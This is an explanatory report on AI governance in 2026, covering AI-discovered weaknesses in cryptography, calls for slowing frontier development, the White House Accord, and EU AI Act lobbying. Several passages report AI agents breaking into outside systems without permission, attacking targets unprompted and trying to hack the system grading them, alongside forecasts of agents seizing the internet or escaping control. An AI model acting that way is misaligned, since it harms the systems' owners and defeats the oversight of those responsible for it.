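Encryption protects bank logins, private messages and software updates with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could solve some of the problems in use today, so governments have been moving to *post-quantum cryptography*, which relies on different problems.

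At first, Anthropic openly published its work on breaking codes. In July 2026, its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

The companies handled the next discoveries differently. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government "promptly" and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose the affected algorithms, the researchers' methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the public faced no immediate threat, but they brought forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half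 of 2027.

Three days earlier, on 2 December, the NSA and two other federal cyber offices had publicly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the call that day.

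Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The centre kept its existing timetable, which calls for the most important systems to move by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse said nobody should treat those dates as optional.

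The US government already had deadlines too. An order Trump signed in June had told agencies to move their most important systems by 2030 or 2031 and everything else by 2035. The discoveries sped up this plan. NIST said it would soon publish a more aggressive timetable for retiring the older standards, according to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

### Secrecy and the NSA's requests

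Officials and companies managed the announcement badly at first. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published unrelated research on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Many people confused this research with the warning. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as an attempt to restore calm and quotes a US official as saying that people "don't need to hoard food."

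Soghoian, a privacy and cybersecurity expert, blamed the secrecy for much of the panic. He feared it would push organisations into rushed upgrades that could take important systems offline. The secrecy was also incomplete. He noted that an outside cryptographer had studied which algorithms the NSA told operators to remove and inferred that the problem might lie in a widely used type, 256-bit elliptic curves.

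The companies' disclosure led to limits on their own research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October, according to unnamed sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

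Altman said publicly that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. The companies' joint statement was less accommodating, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources complained that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

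### How quickly governments acted, and on what

| | Mythos | OpenAI break-ins | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | 7 April, by Anthropic | 21 July, by OpenAI | 2 December, by the US government |
| Early official response | Executive order after 8 weeks | Letter from five senators after 13 days | Request to pause research, by October at Anthropic |
| Content | Voluntary testing and a clearinghouse for software flaws | Questions about the government's own restrictions | Faster move to new encryption, and possible controls on research |
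| Did it bind developers? | The order did not, but the June export directive did | No | Companies complied, but the legal basis is unclear |

The NSA acted on cryptography before the public knew there was a problem. It had several advantages: code-breaking is its specialty, the replacement standards already existed, and it could ask three companies to stop work without waiting for a law.

OpenAI's break-ins exposed a problem that the June order did not really address. The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model shortly before trusted partners receive it, but a company's internal tests can go wrong long before then. The White House Accord of 29 September covers companies' internal controls. Officials had also heard two months of calls for a slowdown by then, so it is hard to know how much the break-ins contributed to the Accord.

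Officials mostly acted on the particular capability they had seen. After Mythos they wrote rules about hacking, and after the discoveries in cryptography they hurried to replace vulnerable encryption. Amodei also wanted to use Mythos to persuade them of the risks from biological weapons and loss of control, but the June order covered neither.

### Whether a demonstration is also an advertisement

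A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors and customers that the model is very powerful. Project Glasswing gave some of the world's largest software buyers access to Mythos. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, and Axios described them as trying to impress Wall Street while reassuring governments.

But an advertisement can be accurate, and outsiders could check much of what Anthropic said about Mythos. The owner of a program can confirm whether a reported flaw exists. The total of 10,000 came from Anthropic, but its partners had little reason to invent flaws in their own products. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison judged that restricting the model was reasonable.

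The cryptography findings are harder to check because the methods are secret, so independent cryptographers have to rely on the companies and on officials who have seen the details. Whitehouse's confirmation makes the findings more credible because a British agency gains nothing from promoting American AI models, but he offered no technical evidence.

The break-ins make a poor advertisement. They showed that OpenAI's agents were skilled hackers, but also that OpenAI had failed to contain them.

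Others in the AI industry have made the opposite complaint to Amodei, that frightening talk is bad publicity and AI needs "better marketing". He rejected this in his essay, writing that people worry because the risks are real. Both complaints may be right about different audiences, since a capability that frightens voters can still attract a company that wants to secure its software.

Anthropic's openness about Mythos may have contributed to the export controls that took two of its models offline in June. That outcome is weak evidence that the openness was not marketing, because Anthropic probably did not foresee it in April.

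## The calls to slow AI development and President Trump's response, July to December 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown in AI development. By mid-September, the heads of several of the largest developers had backed a slowdown. President Trump did not want one, and at the end of September he published a pledge in which six companies promised to check their own safety controls. The pledge did not limit how fast they could develop AI.

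The employees and executives spoke of *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing how fast AI models gain capabilities, without stopping development. They mostly avoided the words "pause" and "stop".

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The only request in the employees' letter is that the US government back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

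The argument for the request starts with *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Society might need more time, but a company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone at once.

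The letter does not describe the tools it asks for. Part of the difficulty is technical, because a country that agreed to slow down would want proof that its rival had too. Mowshowitz pointed to work shared by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. The work found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough information about them. In principle, an inspector could rerun a sample of the calculations a data centre's operator claimed to be running and check whether the results matched.

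People with very different views could sign because the statement asked only for the option to slow down later. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who goes by viemccoy signed despite opposing any stop. Dean Ball, who had helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan before joining OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

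The researcher Andrew Trask counted signatures on the evening of 28 July and compared them with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares probably understate support among researchers, because the headcounts include sales staff and lawyers and the letter had been public for less than a day. A substantial number of Meta employees also signed. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent.

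Many senior people signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, as well as Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Dario Amodei signed with several of his co-founders. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to slow down. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company and cited its own research on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that "at some point in the future" progress might become fast enough to require pacing, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

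One commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought employee letters work when they pressure the signatories' own managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023. The commenter expected this letter to fail because the managers had signed it too, and it was addressed to a government that disliked giving international bodies a say over militarily important technology. Another commenter, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because officials know they cannot judge the technology themselves, and a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

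### Whether the letter understated the danger

Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, went through the letter clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". The letter opens by saying that AI could create a much better future but "that outcome is not guaranteed." Soares said that experts disagree about whether AI has a small or very large chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, somebody would close it at once.

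He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks" because he thought officials would take it to refer to incidents like the recent break-ins, while many signatories had in mind machines that escape control and replace humanity. He thought "security measures" and "oversight" would be useless against an AI that was rapidly improving itself, and that listing them made the problem sound manageable. He would have written that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control." He was still glad that the letter existed, and particularly glad of its plain language about automated research.

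Mowshowitz agreed with much of this. He also found the opening sentence weak and preferred Soares's version of the main clause. But he thought that many people would not have signed the letter if it had used the word "stop", and that the letter's ambiguity was deliberate and right. He argued that an official who accepts that security measures are necessary can learn later that they are not enough. Soares had taken a reference to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases" as self-protection, but Mowshowitz read it as an attempt to attach the request to something the White House was already doing.

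They disagreed partly about whom the letter had to persuade. Mild wording helps collect signatures, and a thousand signatures from inside the companies are hard to dismiss as the work of outsiders. But it gives a president who doubts the danger little reason to change his mind. Tim Fist, a policy researcher whom Mowshowitz discusses, noted that the letter offered no evidence that would persuade lawmakers and did not describe what an intervention would look like.

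On 4 August, a week after the letter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and agreed to a voluntary framework under which the government can review frontier models. Officials had been developing the framework since Trump's order in June, so the letter did not cause it. It dealt with the release of models, not the speed of development. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration decided not to publish the framework, which annoyed smaller developers. Because the threshold for review was secret, companies that were not at the meeting could not tell whether their next model would be covered.

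### Amodei's essay of 12 September

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Within days Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down.

Amodei gave two other reasons for the change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. His other reason was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. He described the agents as a fanatically devoted collective whose members attacked targets without being told to, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them.

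The agents did little economic damage. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same disposition could use a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The disposition is well documented, but the forecast is much less certain because it depends on how quickly capabilities grow and whether defences improve at the same time. The example also concerned a competitor's failure, two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Amodei did acknowledge similar but less severe incidents at his own company, and Mascellino counts four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission.

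Amodei supported a slowdown in 2026, though he had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. He wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or cheat in any significant way, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought even one or two more years before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

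This argument could justify waiting indefinitely, because next year's models will always be more instructive than this year's. Amodei answered that current models already provide almost endless material. He also said that under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

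1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside safety assessors ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
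3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to embedded evaluators, and asked governments to require its competitors to have them too. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators would let one company verify that another was keeping to a limit, if the companies ever agreed on one, but would not slow development themselves.

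AI companies needed the government's help to agree on limits, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, whatever their motives. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging", and Geoff Penington of OpenAI had raised the same antitrust problem when he signed the July letter.

### The other companies' answers

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all agreed publicly by that night, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* by Parekh (2026), who writes about the technology industry. Parekh also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter. Musk's agreement was more surprising because so few of his employees seem to have signed in July. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against the idea two days before the essay appeared, and Parekh sided with him.

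Any of these companies could have slowed its own work at any time, as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out, but their proposals depended on cooperation between competitors and to some extent on regulation. A chief executive who promised to slow down if everyone else did was therefore not committed to anything until everyone else agreed.

OpenAI did make one possible sacrifice when it said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Altman later said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions." But the company was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu, so the delay did not necessarily mean less money for development.

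### Trump's case against a slowdown

The administration's reaction was quick and negative. Parekh wrote on 14 September, two days after the essay, that Washington and Beijing had declined the proposal. On 16 September Huamani and Chan listed "pushback from President Donald Trump" among the main obstacles to it, along with profit and competition with other countries. They wrote that the White House had endorsed the race between companies because it did not want to lose America's lead over China. By the end of the month Amodei was, in Basu's words, a "MAGA bogeyman".

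On the morning of 29 September, Trump presented an AI-powered website for federal services and vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expected to surpass the Industrial Revolution. Hours later he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He then met the company chiefs and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Trump gave reporters several reasons for leaving safety to the companies. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes him as saying that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. He expected people to use frontier models for good, and said of those who don't, "I believe we are going to nab them." He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies for that job, but not the Federal Trade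 Commission, which can sue companies for misleading consumers.

The China argument is the most serious of these reasons, and Amodei accepted much of it. He too opposed letting authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first, but he disagreed about how much of its lead America could give up for safety. A slowdown that applied only to American companies would shrink the lead, so he wanted agreements with China as well as continued limits on its access to chips. If China refused or cheated, he would have to choose between slowing down and protecting the lead, as Trump already had.

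Existing law enforcement does not address the incidents that prompted the calls. The FBI can arrest a person who uses AI to break into a company, but nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to break into anything, and prosecutors could have acted only after the damage was done. Trump's remark about complexity also fits poorly with the Accord, which asks companies to let an outside auditor check whether their controls work. If auditors can do that for a company, it is not obvious why they couldn't do it for the government.

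Vice President JD Vance and White House adviser David Sacks praised the hands-off approach. Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety because of Trump's leadership. Basu read the post as a declaration that the job was done.

Huang, sitting beside the president, said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. If he is right, a slowdown has no purpose, because companies can make models safer as quickly as they make them more capable. Amodei's argument was that safety work had fallen behind. At the White House he said only that AI had "very real risks", that people were still discussing how to deal with them, and that everyone needed to work together to "win and win safely." He had said much the same about China for years, but this time it was most of his message.

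Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had helped create the document, told reporters, "this is a start." Amodei used nearly the same words, but to say that the document did not go far enough.

### Who wrote the Accord, and who signed it

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Zuckerberg had the idea at the state dinner Trump gave for President Xi Jinping of China the week before. He then drafted the text, according to reports summarised in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The unnamed source may have wanted to give Zuckerberg the credit. If the account is right, though, one of the companies that the Accord covers wrote it in about a week.

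The signatories were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman was giving a speech at OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

Support for a slowdown did not predict who signed the Accord. Nadella had backed a slowdown, but Microsoft did not sign, while Huang signed despite having opposed one. The Accord did not ask anyone to slow down, so opponents of a slowdown could sign it comfortably.

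### The four layers

The Accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino describes as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
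2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from all of these people.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The table compares the document with what Amodei had proposed 17 days earlier.

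| Amodei's proposal | The Accord |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| Evaluators examine how the company trains models | Company controls cover training, and the auditor checks the controls |
| Evaluators report incidents | Auditors report to a committee of the company's own board |
| Common safety standards | Regular meetings to set standards |
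| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | None |
| Governments require other developers to match Anthropic | A remark that laws may eventually make sense |
| Agreements with authoritarian governments | None |

The Accord comes closest to Amodei's plan on outside evaluation and common standards. It leaves out the limits on speed, which were the plan's purpose. It adds an internal checking team and a board committee, which were not in his three steps.

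Those additions resemble a settlement Zuckerberg already knew. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, settled a Federal Trade Commission privacy case for $5 billion, under terms that required an independent board committee on privacy, compliance officers and an outside assessor. Banks and other large companies have similar controls, so the resemblance only suggests that he drew on the settlement, but that would explain why a document written so quickly had such a definite structure. The 2019 settlement was a legal order, and Meta can face penalties for breaking it.

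### A comparison with the pledges of 2023

Four of the six signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had made the first set of pledges to President Biden in July 2023. Nvidia had joined that September, and xAI was the only new signatory.

The 2023 pledges covered more subjects, including the protection of model weights and research on harms to society, which the four layers leave out. The Accord has stronger verification. The researchers who later scored the 2023 pledges had to rely on what the companies chose to publish, because nobody inside the companies had the job of verifying the pledges. An auditor under the Accord could look at the controls directly, but the public may learn little because the reports go to the board.

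The Accord also applies to models that companies are training and deploying now, whereas the July 2023 pledges covered only models more powerful than any then available.

Biden's White House was already preparing an executive order when it announced the first pledges, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted at the time, so the companies had reason to expect that their pledges would become rules. Three months later, the order made some of them compulsory. The Accord says that it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law, but Trump continued to oppose federal legislation on AI safety, according to Duball, which gave his signatories reason to expect that their pledges would stay voluntary.

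### A pledge without a penalty

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but he announced no way to enforce it. A signatory that never appoints an auditor would hurt its reputation somewhat, and perhaps lose the president's goodwill, but would face no fine.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the approach in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but said that other questions about governing frontier AI remained open (Londono, 2026). Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the broadcaster NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

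Congress was not close to enacting a penalty. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House task force on AI, and that consensus was hard to reach. Congress works slowly, so almost any AI bill it considers could be called obsolete for the same reason.

The courts may act sooner. Duball reports that a nonprofit and a law firm have brought a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in. They argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI under the state's computer crime law. If they win, companies will have a financial reason to control their agents, whether or not they have pledged to do so. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

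### What could explain the Accord

The Accord came less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, but it also followed two months of incidents and came five weeks before an election. The essay, the incidents, or the approaching election could each have led to the Accord on its own.

If the appeal for pacing was the main cause, the document should include what the appeal requested. It includes a few of the requests, such as outside evaluators and common standards, which demand the least of the companies. Perhaps the appeal worked indirectly. Once the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly asked for a slowdown, the White House needed a response, and a pledge of self-regulation provided one without slowing development. In that case, Amodei would have prompted the government to act without getting what he wanted.

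The incidents influenced the Accord's text more clearly. The clause about models hacking systems in unintended ways describes what OpenAI's agents had done, and Mascellino connects it to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Basu presents the whole Accord as Washington's response to the failures. But the incidents explain the Accord's content better than its timing in late September. OpenAI had disclosed its break-in on 21 July, and the White House meeting in early August produced nothing like the four layers. The incidents also helped cause the calls for pacing, so the effects of the incidents and the calls are hard to separate.

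On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. The report came too late to have shaped the document, but it made the case for outside auditors look stronger.

The evidence that the election influenced the Accord is weaker. Three days after the signing, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats. A company that expects hostile hearings has a reason to want a pledge it can cite. Trump also had a reason to show voters some action on a technology that worried many of them. These motives are plausible, but nothing in the Accord's text reflects them, and Gold's report covers what the companies expected from Congress, not why the president agreed to the Accord.

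The incidents probably determined much of the content of Trump's response, and the public calls for a slowdown probably made some response urgent. Zuckerberg's offer of a ready-made text then made a mild response easy. The drafts and an account of what Trump had planned before the state dinner would test this explanation much better than the order of events does.

### Talks with China

The July letter had asked for an international effort, and the closest thing to one came from the same state visit. The United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Amodei praised the channel in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

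An incident channel lets one government tell the other that something has gone wrong, which could keep a runaway AI agent from being mistaken for a deliberate attack. It does not measure how fast either country is developing AI, and it gives neither a way to slow the other down. It meets the letter's request only loosely, in that any pacing agreement would require the two governments to be talking already.

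Governments also prepare state visits well in advance, so the dialogue may have been under discussion before Amodei published his essay, and perhaps before the July letter.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but didn't say what they were, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America (November 2026).

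Neither government publicly proposed a limit on the speed of development. Still, the talks weaken one objection to pacing, that the two countries could not discuss the subject. Trump had resisted safety rules for American companies but had accepted, at least in words, that America and China needed some shared rules.

### The second essay and the training delay

Meanwhile, Anthropic had kept its unilateral promise by giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, employee-like access to the company. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The assessors can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*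 (November 2026).

Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". In his second essay, published on 30 November, he wrote that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

OpenAI's agreements fit that account, but the company had also signed the Accord, which called for outside evaluators, and was under pressure over its own break-ins. A company also gives up less by accepting evaluators than by delaying. It loses little if it brings in evaluators when a rival does, but it gains time on a rival if it keeps working while that rival delays.

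Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in the essay:

- Developers assess the risks of their models.
- Developers have their models tested and audited.
- Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
- Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Government and industry pace the frontier of AI more generally.

Anthropic had long asked for risk assessment, and some state law already covered it. The speed limits went further than the company's requests to Congress in June, when Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model. Under a release rule, a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one, whereas a limit on self-improvement would apply to internal research, which is where OpenAI's agents had escaped. Amodei offered the principles as an early outline, and he still thought that stopping AI development was neither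 possible nor desirable.

He also wrote that the Accord had "advocated similar steps across the industry," meaning steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. This was a generous reading, because the Accord does not mention employee-like access. He may have preferred to treat Trump's document as a foundation for a law rather than point out what it lacked.

Amodei then announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, a step that no developer had offered in September. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before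 using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

The delay puts Anthropic at a greater disadvantage than its earlier pledges did, because competitors can keep training in the meantime. Its effect on the world is small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, December 2026).

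A large gap is to be expected when only one company delays one stage of its work. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks, and OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers have made no matching promise. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so the exact number of days is very uncertain. But Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and even one year is more than a hundred times what the forecasters expect from Anthropic's delay.

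## Appeals to European, British and Asian leaders

The large developers had appealed to governments outside the United States for years before they called for a slowdown in 2026. Their bargaining position was weaker with the European Union, which was writing a binding law that they wanted to change. Britain and India had less power over them and wanted things from them, such as early access to models and investment in data centres.

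### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act puts heavy duties on *high-risk* uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to decide what to do about general-purpose models like OpenAI's GPT-3, which can screen job applicants or write poems.

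Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. An official who knew about the meeting later complained that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like." In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper describing what it considered good regulation. Perrigo (2023) first published the paper in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, along with details from Commission records he had obtained under freedom of information rules.

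"By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. The table compares OpenAI's main requests with the law the EU passed in 2024.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The AI Act as passed |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Treats them as high-risk only if they have a high-risk use, but adds separate duties for the models |
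| Drop an amendment that made systems high-risk if their output could pass for authentic human work, and rely on labelling | Requires labelling |
| Exempt minor tasks in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions | Exempts systems that do not materially influence decisions, unless they profile people |
| Allow quick safety updates without a long new assessment | Requires a new assessment after a substantial change, unless the developer planned for the change in the first one |

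OpenAI got most of what it asked for. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the exemption for minor tasks "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI." But many others favoured the same approach. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to put the main burden on companies that use AI for risky purposes, and the Commission's original draft already regulated AI mostly by its use. OpenAI said it had written the paper at policymakers' request.

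Altman made the same objection more bluntly in public on 24 May 2023, eight days after he had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that he told journalists in London that OpenAI would try to meet the high-risk rules, "and if we can't, we'll cease operating" in the EU. He also said he had heard that the draft was "going to get pulled back". Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave" (DW, 2023).

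Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said legislators would not be "blackmailed by American companies", according to The Decoder (2023). Altman's remark probably changed nothing, since the Parliament's lead committees had approved separate duties for general-purpose models on 11 May, before he spoke, and the full Parliament kept them in June.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, accused Altman of taking his agenda to individual countries and said this would not affect the plans in Brussels. Within six months, pressure from national governments almost stopped the law, though the companies behind that pressure were European.

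### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, and Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, were then Europe's best hopes of competing with OpenAI. Both wanted the EU's AI Act to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. Mistral had excellent access to the French government through its adviser Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, made a similar case in Berlin.

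In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy told the other EU governments that they opposed binding rules for these models. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Negotiators settled the matter in December with two tiers of binding duties:

- Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, help the companies that build on it to understand it, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material.
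- If a model poses *systemic risk*, its developer must also test it, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations.

That threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's executive order, low enough to cover GPT-4, which the American rule had missed.

The three governments therefore did not get their main demand. Nor were the tiers a concession to them, since Spain, which was chairing the Council, had proposed tiers in October. They had more success with the details. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk, which suited Mistral. Developers can also use a code of practice to show that they comply. Mistral's 2023 models were far too small for the upper tier.

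The companies' appeals probably mattered, because the two governments adopted their argument almost unchanged. But President Emmanuel Macron already wanted a French AI champion, and he criticised the December deal after his negotiators had failed to stop it. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million. The partnership annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard about European independence throughout the autumn.

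### The code of practice and the delay

The code of practice turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties took effect. It has three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The code therefore has more force than the White House pledges. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

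| Company | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral | Signed | Support for common rules, with varying enthusiasm |
| Google | Signed | Wanted Europeans to have its tools, but feared the rules would slow Europe's AI |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Called the rest harmful to innovation and the copyright terms overreach |
| Meta | Refused | Said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act |

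Microsoft, Amazon and Aleph Alpha signed as well. The Commission's first list of signatories did not include any Chinese developer.

A week before the European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked it to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, ruled out any pause. Mistral then signed the code anyway.

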